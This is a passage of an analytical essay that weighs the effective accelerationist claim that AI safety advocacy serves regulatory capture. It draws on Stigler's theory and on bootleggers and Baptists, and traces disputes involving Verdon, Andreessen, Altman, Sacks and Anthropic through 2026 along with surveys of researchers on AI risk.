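# The effective accelerationist claim that AI safety advocacy is regulatory capture by "decels"

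## Effective accelerationism, "decels" and the theory of regulatory capture

Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is a movement that began online in 2022. Its members want faster technological progress, above all in artificial intelligence, and oppose central control of it. They use "decel", short for "decelerationist", as an insult for anyone who wants AI slowed or restricted. Their best-known political charge is that decels' warnings that advanced AI could do severe harm help the largest AI companies and the state take control of the technology.

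The charge combines three claims that can be true or false separately. The motive claim is that people warn of AI danger in order to gain protection from competitors. The effect claim is that safety rules would protect incumbents (established companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google), whatever the rules' supporters intend. The state-control claim is that safety rules would let government and a few companies share control of AI. A critic can accept the effect claim and still believe that every safety advocate, meaning anyone who argues publicly for measures against severe harm from advanced AI, is sincere. A government could also gain a great deal of control through rules that incumbents oppose.

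### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture is the process by which regulation comes to serve the regulated industry, or some other special interest, instead of the public. Economists associate the idea with *The theory of economic regulation*, a 1971 article by George Stigler of the University of Chicago. It proposed that an industry generally acquires its regulation, which is then "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*.

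The state has a power to coerce that no company has, and Stigler listed four things an industry might want from it: cash subsidies, control over the entry of new rivals, measures against substitute products (butter producers would like to suppress margarine), and help in fixing prices. Cash is less attractive than it looks because every newcomer to the industry can claim a share, whereas control over entry keeps the gains among the existing firms. Stigler therefore hypothesised that every industry with enough political power will try to control entry. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, the federal airline regulator, which had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. Stigler's explanation for why the public puts up with this, which ProMarket (2021) traces to the economist Mancur Olson, is that a compact group of producers can organise and pay for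 lobbying far more easily than a mass of consumers can.

Stigler tested the theory on state weight limits for trucks. By the early 1930s every American state had such limits, and railroads were losing short-haul freight to trucks. If the limits served the railroads, they should have been tighter where rail hauls were short. Stigler found that pattern across the states, along with looser limits where farmers owned many trucks and where the roads were good. Those three factors explained about half of the variation in the limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. Texas and Louisiana favored the railroads more openly. A truck that served two or more railroad stations, and so competed with the railroad, could carry 7,000 pounds there, while a truck that served only one could carry 14,000. Stigler compared the rules with the interests of the groups they affected, so he didn't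 need to know what any legislator or lobbyist privately thought.

Stigler held that small firms have more influence in politics than in the market, so the biggest firms do not always win. Under the oil import quotas of 1959, for example, the smallest refineries received quotas worth 11.4 percent of their daily input, while the largest received 3.8 percent. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports the view of Sam Peltzman, who extended Stigler's theory, that rules can reduce competition and still do good on balance. Large drug companies can bear the cost of proving a medicine safe and effective more easily than small innovators can, and many smaller banks left the market after the Dodd-Frank financial reforms of 2010. On this view, the effect claim, if true, describes a drawback of AI safety rules that should be weighed against any harm they prevent.

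### Baptists and bootleggers

Stigler's theory covers industries and the state but leaves little room for moral campaigners. Bruce Yandle, then executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, added them in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). In an earlier government job, he had reviewed proposed regulations and tried to cut their cost. He had expected industry to welcome this, but found that some companies feared he would succeed.

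His own example was the Sunday closing law. Baptists campaign for it because they think drinking is wrong. Bootleggers support it because it closes legal bars and liquor stores for a day, leaving them the customers. The Independent Institute also tells the story with Prohibition, the national ban on alcohol from 1920 to 1933. Religious campaigners wanted the ban on moral grounds, and bootleggers' incomes rose because it removed their legal competitors. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied this version to AI in a June 2023 essay.

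In the bootleggers and Baptists theory, the Baptist need not be dishonest, and the bootlegger does better with an honest one, who can persuade voters. Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999) adds that the Baptist then monitors enforcement of the rule. Yandle argues that neither moral appeals nor campaign money alone produces lasting regulation: "It takes both." Proof that a safety advocate is sincere would therefore weaken the claim about motive but not the claim about effect. Likewise, a company's profit from a rule doesn't show why campaigners wanted it.

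Yandle thought the details of a regulation showed the bootleggers' influence. Bootleggers would not support a ban on *drinking* on Sundays, because they want less competition, not less drinking. The American Clean Air Act of 1977 required expensive scrubbers on every new coal-fired power plant, even one that burned clean coal. Most environmental groups celebrated, and so did producers of dirty coal in the eastern states, because the rule removed the advantage of their western rivals' cleaner coal. Yandle also described cases closer to the motive claim, in which "the bootleggers show up in Baptist costumes". For example, when Congress threatened the subsidy for corn-based ethanol, the National Corn Growers Association took up global warming as a cause.

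### The origins of e/acc

E/acc grew out of late-night conversations on Twitter rather than out of this economics. The earliest known reference to it is a newsletter that four pseudonymous authors, @BasedBeffJezos, @bayeslord, @zestular and @creatine_cycle, published in May 2022. The name is a play on effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to try to work out how to do the most good. Many of its members think advanced AI could cause human extinction.

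"Beff Jezos" was the pseudonym of Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian mathematical physicist who had studied at McGill University and the University of Waterloo and worked at Google on machine learning for quantum computers. In 2022 he co-founded Extropic, a start-up that designs chips for AI. Forbes revealed his identity on 1 December 2023, supported by a voice comparison from a forensics centre at the University of Colorado Denver, and later that month Extropic announced $14.1 million in seed funding. For a year and a half, most readers of Beff Jezos had not known that he was building an AI hardware company. This does not weaken his arguments, but anyone who looks for a commercial interest behind safety advocates' warnings has as much reason to look for one behind e/acc.

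*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, which Verdon wrote as Beff in July 2022, sets out a case against regulation. He begins with competition, arguing that capitalism steers resources towards the companies and states, or "meta-organisms", that are useful to civilisation as a whole. He then borrows Ronald Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection from biology, under which a population's average fitness rises at a rate proportional to its variance in fitness.

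A simple model shows why. Let type *i* make up a share pᵢ of a population and grow at a fixed rate fᵢ, so that the average growth rate is f̄ = Σ pᵢfᵢ. Each share then changes at the rate pᵢ(fᵢ − f̄), and the average changes at the rate Σ pᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)², which is the variance of the growth rates. If half of an industry grows by 2 percent a year and half by 10 percent, the average of 6 percent rises at first by 0.16 percentage points a year, as the faster half gains share. If every firm grows by 6 percent, the variance is zero and the average does not change.

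Verdon then argues that regulators cannot steer a chaotic system that they can only partly observe and must model crudely. Even total surveillance would not be enough, because any model simple enough for humans to read would still be too simple. Hierarchies also cope badly with corruption at the top and with information that degrades on the way up. Central planners suppress variance to make their job manageable. By Fisher's theorem, this slows adaptation, so a system left free to adapt eventually overtakes one that planners keep static. Verdon concludes that the free market should find the uses for new technologies.

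The argument is weakest where it moves from biology to policy. Fitness in the theorem amounts to growth, and a company can grow while its products injure people who never bought them. A rule that removes only the most harmful products lowers the variance while raising the average benefit.

Verdon does not argue from regulatory capture in the Notes. The closest he comes is the phrase "corruption of root nodes", by which he means an engineering fault of hierarchies, not something that benefits a company. He calls his opponents there "proponents of deceleration" and "AGI alarmists", not "decels". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking.) The variance argument does not depend on whether regulators are dishonest or incumbents profit.

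### The March 2023 Twitter Space

Control became a prominent theme in March 2023, when Verdon and bayeslord held a live audio conversation on Twitter with Andreessen and Amjad Masad, the head of the coding company Replit. The unofficial transcript, diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca*, has gaps and typing errors, so its wording is approximate.

Verdon wanted e/acc to counter pessimism about technology, which he called a "decel psyop" and linked to a wish for power. He said decels want to decide how to slice up a limited pie, which they can do only if things slow down, because fast-moving technology branches away from whatever they control. He returned to the variance argument, saying that people who want control kill variance because uniform things are easier to control, so deceleration and the pursuit of control "are the same goal". Masad described decels as typically rich people,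 cut off from the rest of society, who "don't let us do anything".

In describing the threat, bayeslord pointed to a 2019 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom on the "vulnerable world hypothesis", the idea that some future technology could make the devastation of civilisation almost certain under present political arrangements. With the caveat "super paraphrasing", bayeslord summarised Bostrom's recommendation as a global panopticon with predictive policing and a world government. Bostrom himself argued only that if the world were vulnerable in this way, it would need much stronger policing and global governance to be safe. It worried bayeslord that such ideas were meeting money and political influence, particularly that of Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur and EA donor. This was an early form of the state-control claim. Andreessen drew a historical parallel between communist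 elites and the "priestly class of intellectuals" who would plan civilisation's path.

Andreessen also brought up incumbents. He argued that global companies tend to comply worldwide with the strictest law they face, so a European rule can spread across the world. His example was the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's privacy law, which California had since copied. He said it had "backfired" and strengthened the large companies, but offered no figures. "Backfired" implies that legislators had wanted something else, so he was making the effect claim, not the motive claim. He also took the staff of the big AI companies at their word. He thought they were locking down their models because they were "wrapped up in x-risk", the fear of human extinction. The speakers accused decels of wanting power, but none of them, in the transcript, accused an AI company of talking about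 danger in order to shut out competitors.

They did anticipate licences. When Masad asked about controls on GPUs, the chips developers use to train AI, bayeslord answered that EAs had suggested them and had also talked about licences for training models, which would be "a massive risk" for acceleration. Later bayeslord joked about a future regulator of matrix multiplication that would leave an algorithm stuck in phase 3 trials at a cost of a billion dollars.

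### Altman asks for a licence

About ten weeks later, on 16 May 2023, Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the leading AI company, proposed such a licence himself before a United States Senate subcommittee. According to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), he first suggested that the government "might consider" licensing and testing requirements for models above a threshold of capabilities. He was more definite when Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses what rules they would make if they were king or queen for a day. Altman wanted a new agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and revoke licences when necessary. He also wanted audits by independent experts and safety standards with specific tests, such as whether a model can copy itself and escape from its developer's computers.

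Senator Jon Ossoff then asked Altman whom such a law should cover. Altman replied that it should not stop innovation by smaller companies, open-source projects and researchers working at a smaller scale. He said the easiest threshold would be the amount of computing power that goes into a model, but he preferred one based on what a model can do, such as manipulate people's beliefs or help create new biological agents. Developers below the threshold could work under "a different framework", though there "still may need to be some rules there". He was therefore offering smaller developers an exemption from the licence, but not from all regulation. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that the licence was for more powerful future systems, not for what models could do at the time.

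The other witnesses disagreed in a way that only partly fits Yandle's theory. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a critic of OpenAI, told the senators that the big companies' plan amounted to "Trust us". He wanted an agency and a safety review like the one for new drugs, which was much the same as what Altman, the head of OpenAI, had asked for. But Christina Montgomery of IBM, a far older company, wanted rules for particular uses of AI and said she did not think a new agency was necessary, though she later accepted that one might be needed. Senator Richard Durbin could not recall large companies ever coming before the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them". Quartz's *The executive behind ChatGPT called for Congress to regulate AI* called Altman's request "a smart maneuver", arguing that a company that expects regulation may as well seem welcoming and help shape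 it. That is a milder suspicion than the motive claim, because a company can want a say in the rules without wanting to keep rivals out.

The testimony became the main evidence for the capture charge because the market leader had publicly asked for licensing, which controls entry to the market, and Stigler expected every powerful industry to seek such control. Altman's exemption weakens the comparison but does not remove it. Students and small start-ups would need no licence, but a start-up would need one once it caught up with OpenAI and became a serious rival. So would the developer of an equally capable open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify.

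Altman's reasons are harder to establish. He told Kennedy that he held no equity in OpenAI, which removes the simplest financial motive for him but not for the company. When Senator Cory Booker asked whether he worried about AI being concentrated in a few corporations, Altman said he expected many developers but only a few at the leading edge. He saw danger in that and said consumers would need enough companies to have a choice, but he also saw a benefit, since the government would have fewer companies to keep "a careful eye on".

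## The case that safety advocacy serves large AI companies and the state

Accelerationists argue that fear of AI creates demand for rules, which the leading companies help to write. In their account, compliance costs about the same for every developer, so small firms and the makers of open-weight models cannot afford it and drop out, leaving the leaders with less competition. Like Yandle's theory, the argument does not require anyone to be lying.

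Andreessen, who co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), gave the argument its best-known form three weeks after Altman asked the Senate to require licences for AI developers. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) called the public debate about AI a moral panic that inflates "what may be a legitimate concern" until people can no longer deal with it sensibly. On this account, a real danger could lead to panic and calls for new laws as easily as an imaginary one. Fortune (2023) reported that he said later that month that "the hysterical freakout has arrived in Washington" and in Brussels, and that he had felt unable to let the calls for new laws continue.

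He then applied Yandle's theory to AI. The Baptists, he wrote, sincerely believe that AI threatens humanity ("strap them to a polygraph, they really mean it"). The bootleggers are chief executives who would earn more if regulation created "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors" protected from start-ups and open-source rivals. Andreessen thought the bootleggers tend to win "even when the Baptists are right".

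His precedent was the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. He wrote that reformers wanted to break up the "too big to fail" banks, but the big banks co-opted the law and by 2023 were much larger than in 2008. This argument for the effect claim is incomplete, because the largest banks had also bought failing rivals during the crisis, before Congress acted, so their size doesn't show what the law did.

Andreessen also questioned the Baptists' motives. Anyone who receives a salary or grant to "foster AI panic" is probably a bootlegger, he wrote, and professional AI safety experts are "paid to be doomers". This differs from the motive claim, because a researcher's salary is not protection from competitors. The critic Alan Jacobs, who published an annotated copy of the essay, followed one of the links Andreessen gave as evidence and found a project in which Stanford researchers had identified many benefits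 of AI along with some causes for concern. The same test of financial interest applies to Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI start-ups.

### Fixed costs and open models

In July 2023 Andreessen argued on an a16z podcast that rules would keep out big companies' rivals. "Big companies basically want a government-protected cartel," he said. He said they want every AI business to need "fleets of lawyers and policy-affairs people", hires from government and long compliance checklists. *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the ‘big companies’* (Confino, 2023) reports that an a16z spokesperson declined to say which companies he meant.

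A fixed compliance cost takes a larger share of revenue from a small company than from a large one. A cost of $5 million a year is 0.05 percent of revenue for a company with annual revenue of $10 billion and 50 percent for one with $10 million. An exemption like the one Altman proposed only postpones the cost until the smaller company grows.

Open-weight developers may earn nothing from the people who download a model, and after release they can neither monitor its use nor withdraw every copy. A law requiring them to do either would in practice forbid them to publish their models. Andreessen told the podcast that the lobbying was meant to protect big companies from open source as well as from start-ups, and that a ban on open-source AI would be an attack on free speech. He was also a director of Meta, which released the open-weight model Llama 2 that month. Large AI companies therefore had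 opposing interests in such rules, which complicates his account of a single cartel.

Bill Gurley of the venture capital firm Benchmark made a similar case at a Los Angeles conference in September 2023, where he had the audience shout "Regulation is the friend of the incumbent!" (Mollman, 2023, *Bill Gurley rails against regulatory capture in AI*). Benchmark had invested in Tropos Networks, whose wireless equipment hundreds of mayors hoped to use for free public wi-fi. Gurley said Verizon and Comcast responded in Philadelphia by lobbying the Pennsylvania legislature to pass bills that protected them from such challengers, and similar rules soon spread to other states. In his account, incumbents used a legislature to block a cheaper rival, but no moral campaigners were involved, so the example provides little evidence about rules that also have a safety purpose.

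Turning to AI, Gurley said that incumbents were spreading a negative message about open source in Washington "precisely because they know it's their biggest threat". His talk gave little support for this claim about motive, but Mollman added a remark that helps. In March 2023 Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, had told The Verge that it would be unwise to open-source very powerful AI because people could do great harm with it, but that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side". An insider thus admitted that commercial interest weighed more than safety at the time. Sutskever was explaining why OpenAI kept its own models closed, though, so his remark doesn't show why it wanted rules for everyone else's.

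Gurley drew on Stigler and his own investments, so he is an ally of e/acc on this point rather than a spokesman for it. Andreessen is closer to the movement. He once called Beff Jezos a "patron saint of techno-optimism", according to *Guillaume Verdon*, a December 2024 interview page from Reason. In a 2026 interview on the podcast Manifold, Verdon named Andreessen and Garry Tan, the head of the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, among the technology figures who had "espoused e/acc".

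### Verdon on an AI cartel

Verdon was making the regulatory capture argument by December 2023, when he gave a long interview under his own name. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, he says that e/acc wanted to expose certain manoeuvres by AI incumbents. He says some of their proposals "might be useful for regulatory capture", and that the "doomer-ism mindset was maybe instrumental to those ends". This hedged claim is more cautious than Andreessen's version. It also targets the incumbents, who could exploit the fears of researchers who knew nothing of the plan.

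Verdon worried more about the state. He saw a "correlated interest" between the biggest companies and the government, and thought that if they grew too close they could form a "government backed AI cartel" with absolute power over people who had no AI of their own. He wanted "separation of AI and state". He drew his reasoning from quantum computing, where engineers spread information across many fragile components so that one fault cannot destroy it. He thought a hierarchy with a few people at the top lacked this protection. His example was OpenAI, where a few board members had almost brought down the company the month before by dismissing Altman. Verdon said that some leaders of big technology companies were good people, but that a centralised structure becomes a target for anyone who wants to seize it.

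This is the strongest form of the state-control claim because it does not depend on the intentions of anyone now in charge. Verdon ranked such a concentration of power among the greatest existential risks. He thought it much more likely than the doomers' scenarios, since there are many historical examples of central power leading to atrocities and none of a hostile AI.

Lex Fridman, the host, objected that either slowing down or speeding up could centralise power or spread it. He also asked what would happen if one company pulled far ahead without state help. Verdon answered that progress would be exponential but not sudden, and that open-source models could prevent such dominance if they stayed close behind the leaders. His case against rules therefore depends partly on the gap between open-source models and the leaders, because if it widened in a free market, power would concentrate even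 without a regulator.

Verdon argued that the market would work better than "heavy-handed regulations that are written by the incumbents". He said that whoever deploys an AI system should be liable for what it does, and that customers will avoid unreliable products, so competition will select for safe ones. Fridman then read him four recommendations from a paper by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers: access for independent auditors, a third of AI research budgets for safety, mandatory precautions for models with dangerous capabilities, and legal liability for foreseeable harm. Verdon called the budget share arbitrary. He expected customers to demand third-party audits without a law, and he had already endorsed liability. On audits and liability, he disagreed with the researchers more about whether the state should impose requirements than about what developers should do.

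Markets punish products that fail their buyers, but they are less reliable when the product harms someone else. Liability also cannot recover more than a company owns, so a developer worth $1 billion has little more to lose from a $100 billion disaster than from a $1 billion one. Verdon's remedy is therefore weakest for the severe harms that most concern safety advocates. When Fridman raised imperfect information and bad actors, Verdon replied that free speech and the free flow of information would help people find the useful technologies.

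In the Manifold interview, Verdon described a "weird correlation" between regulatory capture and doomers' arguments for merging AI laboratories with the state. He wanted machine speech to have protections like those of the American First Amendment, and computing power to have protections like the Second Amendment's right to bear arms, so that no central authority could decide what people think. In his worst case, a world government absorbs the top laboratories, persuades people that they cannot be trusted with AI, and uses its own AI to manufacture consent. The host, Steve Hsu, argued that only a world government could control AI, because any country that could keep building it would win. That reasoning applies to a permanent global ban, but it does not show that a national testing rule would lead to one.

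Hsu said that most doomers mean well. Verdon agreed that most did, but blamed "their bosses or their boss's boss". He called Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, a good person who underestimated how easily someone less honest could take over the company. He also speculated that Anthropic might want central control of AI to make the future safe, which would be a hidden motive but not a commercial one. Verdon had also softened a little on regulation. He said some might eventually be acceptable, but no current proposal had the right scope, and having no regulation was best "for now".

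### Sacks, Clark and Amodei

The charge reached the White House in October 2025, after Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay called *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*. The essay compares people facing advanced AI to a child afraid of shapes in a dark bedroom, except that when the light comes on, the creatures are real. Clark wrote that he was both optimistic about the technology and deeply afraid of it, and he urged AI companies to listen to the public's worries and share more information.

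David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's "AI czar", responded on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He held it "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" that he said was harming start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Sacks was making both the motive claim, by calling this a strategy, and the effect claim, by alleging harm to start-ups. Clark's essay expressing fear is not evidence for either claim, and it would read the same whether his fear was sincere or calculated.

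Clark called the attack "perplexing". The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* traces the dispute to Anthropic's support for SB 53, a California law that requires AI developers to be transparent and protects whistleblowers. Clark said the company would have preferred a single federal standard and had backed the state law only because Congress had failed to act. He argued that simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups could help "the entire ecosystem", and that AI products should carry the equivalent of the labels on food and medicine. He also warned that without openness, AI might face restrictive regulation like that imposed on the nuclear industry.

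A week after Sacks's post, Amodei replied that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense, and that SB 53 exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million. The point about customers answers only part of the charge, because the capture argument concerns start-ups that train competing models rather than those that build apps on Anthropic's models. The exemption is a better answer, but it covers a competitor only while its revenue stays below the limit.

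Someone can also take the danger of capture seriously and still support a particular law. The policy analyst Dean Ball has argued, in the podcast host Robert Wiblin's summary, that premature regulation could leave AI in the hands of "bodies captured by AI interests" and make open-source alternatives harder to build. Ball opposed a California bill in 2024 but supported another, SB 53, a year later, after new "reasoning" models had impressed him.

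### The 2026 call to slow down

Amodei went much further in June 2026, when his *Policy on the AI Exponential* and an accompanying framework proposed mandatory tests of advanced models for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government could block models that failed. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted new accusations that Anthropic wanted to "lock in its own dominance", and such accusations followed. The Washington Examiner's opinion article *Anthropic Armageddon* compared the plan to letting makers of brand-name drugs design the approval process for generic ones, and listed restrictions on open source first among its effects. The article said the comparison held "regardless of Amodei's specific motivations", so it concerns only the plan's effects. Lawfare notes that Amodei has repeatedly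 said regulation should spare smaller companies that are not at the frontier.

In August Sacks called any new regulator "a DMV for AI", referring to the American vehicle-licensing offices known for their queues. He said that models would wait in line for approval while China imposed no such limits. Fortune (2026) also quotes Amodei's reply to his critics, in which he wrote that the most accurate criticism of AI companies was that they had not yet delivered on their big promises to benefit the world, and that people should make that criticism "instead of all this stuff about messaging and marketing".

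The sharpest dispute began in September, when Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay arguing that the major AI companies should slow down together. He offered to give outside evaluators desks, access badges and company laptops, and named METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, as a suitable group. He also wanted Congress to require transparency and third-party audits. Because competitors who agree to slow down may break antitrust law, he wanted the government to mediate or at least enable their talks, with a narrow waiver for some safety discussions. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman promised OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators, and that Elon Musk of SpaceX also responded favourably.

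Amodei's justification was that a commercial race to the bottom can increase the risk of serious harm. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in that position gains if all competitors keep their current positions, even if its leader's fear is genuine. Karpf is not an accelerationist, and he objected to letting the industry regulate itself.

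Sacks, by then out of the White House, told the companies to "stop pretending" that they needed to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". He also denied that METR was independent of Anthropic's investors and staff. The commentator Erick Erickson took up his case in *Against AI regulatory capture* (The Alpena News, 2026), arguing that a large company easily absorbs the fixed cost of audits and a start-up cannot, whereas liability grows with the harm a product does. Amodei had asked for audits and not mentioned liability. This is a useful test of motive, since a company that wanted only safety might accept both. But liability can also burden small firms more, since a judgment that Anthropic could pay might bankrupt a start-up.

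Erickson also pointed out that Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, two early investors in Anthropic, fund AI safety groups. The two donors may have an interest in rules that favour Anthropic. These ties do not show whether the investment or the worry about AI came first, and a donor who feared AI might well have funded both Anthropic and safety groups.

On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. In *Buist v. Anthropic* they allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, in breach of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, explains that the plaintiffs built the complaint without leaked emails or secret witnesses because the alleged agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". Amodei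 had written that some talks would need a waiver. Two days later Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one, and the next day its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that joint work with Google DeepMind and Anthropic had begun weeks earlier. To the plaintiffs, the request for a waiver proves that the companies knew they were coordinating.

The plaintiffs do not allege that the safety concerns are fake, so the suit gives little support to the claim about motive. The conduct they object to is not regulatory capture either, because the companies allegedly acted without an exemption from Congress or an order from any agency. A waiver would bring the case closer to Andreessen's "government-blessed" cartel. Even then, a slowdown would protect the leading companies only if it also bound start-ups and open-weight developers, which would otherwise have time to catch up.

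The companies approached both Congress and federal regulators about an exemption that Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes as broad. This was a larger request than the narrow waiver in Amodei's essay. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called it "a ruse". The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller was less suspicious, arguing in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law already leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. If he is right, the companies have a weaker case for special treatment, though they may simply want more legal certainty than existing law gives them.

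Joe Lonsdale, co-founder of the data company Palantir, made the state-control claim at a Reuters event in Austin that month. He called what OpenAI and Anthropic were pushing "very dangerous" and warned against "an oligopoly that controls all of our policy here with the government". Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* (2026) reports that he objected mainly to people close to the two companies paying outside groups to campaign for stricter rules. Lonsdale is an investor in Anthropic and said he was proud of it. Rules that entrenched Anthropic would presumably make him richer, so self-interest explains his warning less well than it explains warnings from investors in its rivals.

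The Trump administration showed little enthusiasm for joining such an oligopoly and dismissed the companies' request as "moat-digging", an attempt to build a barrier against competitors. This does not answer Verdon's fear that later leaders could seize such a structure. But in 2026 the pressure for a partnership came from the companies, while the White House repeated the accelerationists' charge against them.

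## How safety researchers answer the charge

Clark and Amodei answered Sacks by pointing to exemptions for start-ups, but both have a stake in the company he accused. Alexander (2026) gave a fuller reply from outside the industry in October, calling the regulatory capture story "clearly false" in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. Scott Alexander is a psychiatrist and blogger, and hardly neutral, since he helped write *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario about AI escaping human control. He argues that experts outside the companies are as worried as those inside, that company leaders had the same fears before they had companies, and that such a plot would be "incredibly dumb".

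### Experts outside the companies

Alexander begins with a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, who had presented papers at large conferences. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, led the survey. Alexander reports that over half of the researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would wipe out humanity or leave it permanently and severely disempowered, and that 72 percent wanted safety research to have a higher priority.

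Grace has described the method in most detail for the previous wave, in 2023. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the team wrote to everyone it could reach who had published in six leading venues, around 20,000 people. Of these, 2,778 took part, a response rate of 15 percent. The team randomly assigned each respondent one of three extinction questions, whose wording appears in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). One was about the probability that future AI advances would cause extinction or similar disempowerment. Another was about the same probability within the next 100 years, and the third covered only cases in which humans could not control advanced AI systems.

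The median answer was 5 percent for the first two questions and 10 percent for the one about loss of control. These medians are inconsistent, because loss of control is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction and so cannot be more likely than all of them combined. Different people answered each question, so no individual was necessarily inconsistent, but the estimates are clearly rough. They also vary widely. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives a mean of 16.2 percent for the 1,321 people who answered the general question, about three times the median, so a minority must have given very high numbers.

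In the journal version of the 2023 results, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report that between 38 and 51 percent of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. Alexander's "over half" for 2024 could therefore reflect a small rise in concern or just the choice of question.

A low response rate could distort the results of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024). When Grace presented them online, a commenter objected that researchers who don't worry about AI may never have opened the survey. AI Impacts replies that the invitation did not mention risk and that about 95 percent of those who answered any question reached the end. Only 10.3 percent of respondents said they had been particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Those who had thought about the subject "a little" or "very little" gave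 the same median estimate as everyone else, 5 percent.

The audience at a public event on the subject at Harvard University is an example of strong self-selection. Before the event, they answered a version of the general question, and their median answer fell in the 40 to 60 percent range. They also differed from the researchers in other ways and answered more than two years later, but the contrast makes it less likely that committed worriers dominated Grace's sample.

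The most useful evidence on the motive claim is AI Impacts' comparison of industry and academia, in which both groups gave medians of at least 5 percent. This supports a slightly weaker statement than Alexander's: academics are worried too, though perhaps not to exactly the same degree. Familiarity with the arguments may matter more than employer. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes a survey in which the experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned. That finding fits poorly with the steady 5 percent in Grace's data. It could mean that knowing the arguments produces concern, or that people who are already concerned are the ones who study them.

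Alexander also cites Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning. In 2023 Hinton left Google to warn the public full-time and put the chance that AI would destroy humanity at between 10 and 50 percent. Bengio turned to activism the same year. Alexander writes that neither was affiliated with a major AI company, but this is true of Hinton only after he resigned, so Bengio is the better example. Of the three prizewinners, only LeCun has an AI company to protect, worth $3 billion, and he says he isn't worried.

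Public estimates by other well-known people show no obvious pattern by employer either. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists 10 to 25 percent for Amodei, 20 percent for Bengio and less than 0.01 percent for LeCun. The highest estimates, above 80 percent, come from people who work outside the leading AI companies, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence since the 2000s.

All this makes it very unlikely that AI companies invented the fear, but it does not count against Verdon's more cautious suggestion that incumbents found a sincere fear useful.

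### Fears older than the companies

Amodei was discussing the danger long before he had a company to protect. In October 2013 he took part in a conversation with Yudkowsky and others, with a transcript of 62 pages, about how to prevent superintelligence from destroying humanity. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed then, and Alexander notes that Amodei did not work in technology. Altman also wrote about the danger early. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes his blog post from February 2015, ten months before he and others announced OpenAI, which called superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity".

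Amodei feared AI before he had a company, so a wish to shut out competitors cannot explain why he came to fear it. That wish could still explain how he uses the fear. Someone who has sincerely believed a thing for thirteen years may come to prefer the remedies that suit his company once he runs one worth a great deal of money.

Alexander cites evidence from 2017 that bears on that possibility. Amodei, then an OpenAI employee, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that he feared an arms race in which developers would neglect safety, and hoped that they would cooperate. He asked of organisations that might join the field later, "Can we make them cooperate as well?" He hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who suggested to OpenAI's executives a coalition of AI laboratories that would eventually coordinate with an international body similar to NATO. Hedley later told The New Yorker that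 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept asking "How do we win?" and did not understand how the coalition would help the company beat its competitors.

If the coalition had been a commercial scheme, Brockman would have been the person to appreciate it, so the story counts against the motive claim. But it gives some support to the state-control claim, because a group of leading laboratories working with an international authority is close to what Verdon fears. Amodei's call in September 2026 for the companies to slow down together looks more like an idea he has held for nine years than a new pretext, though that will do little to reassure people who dislike the idea.

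### Whether a plot would pay

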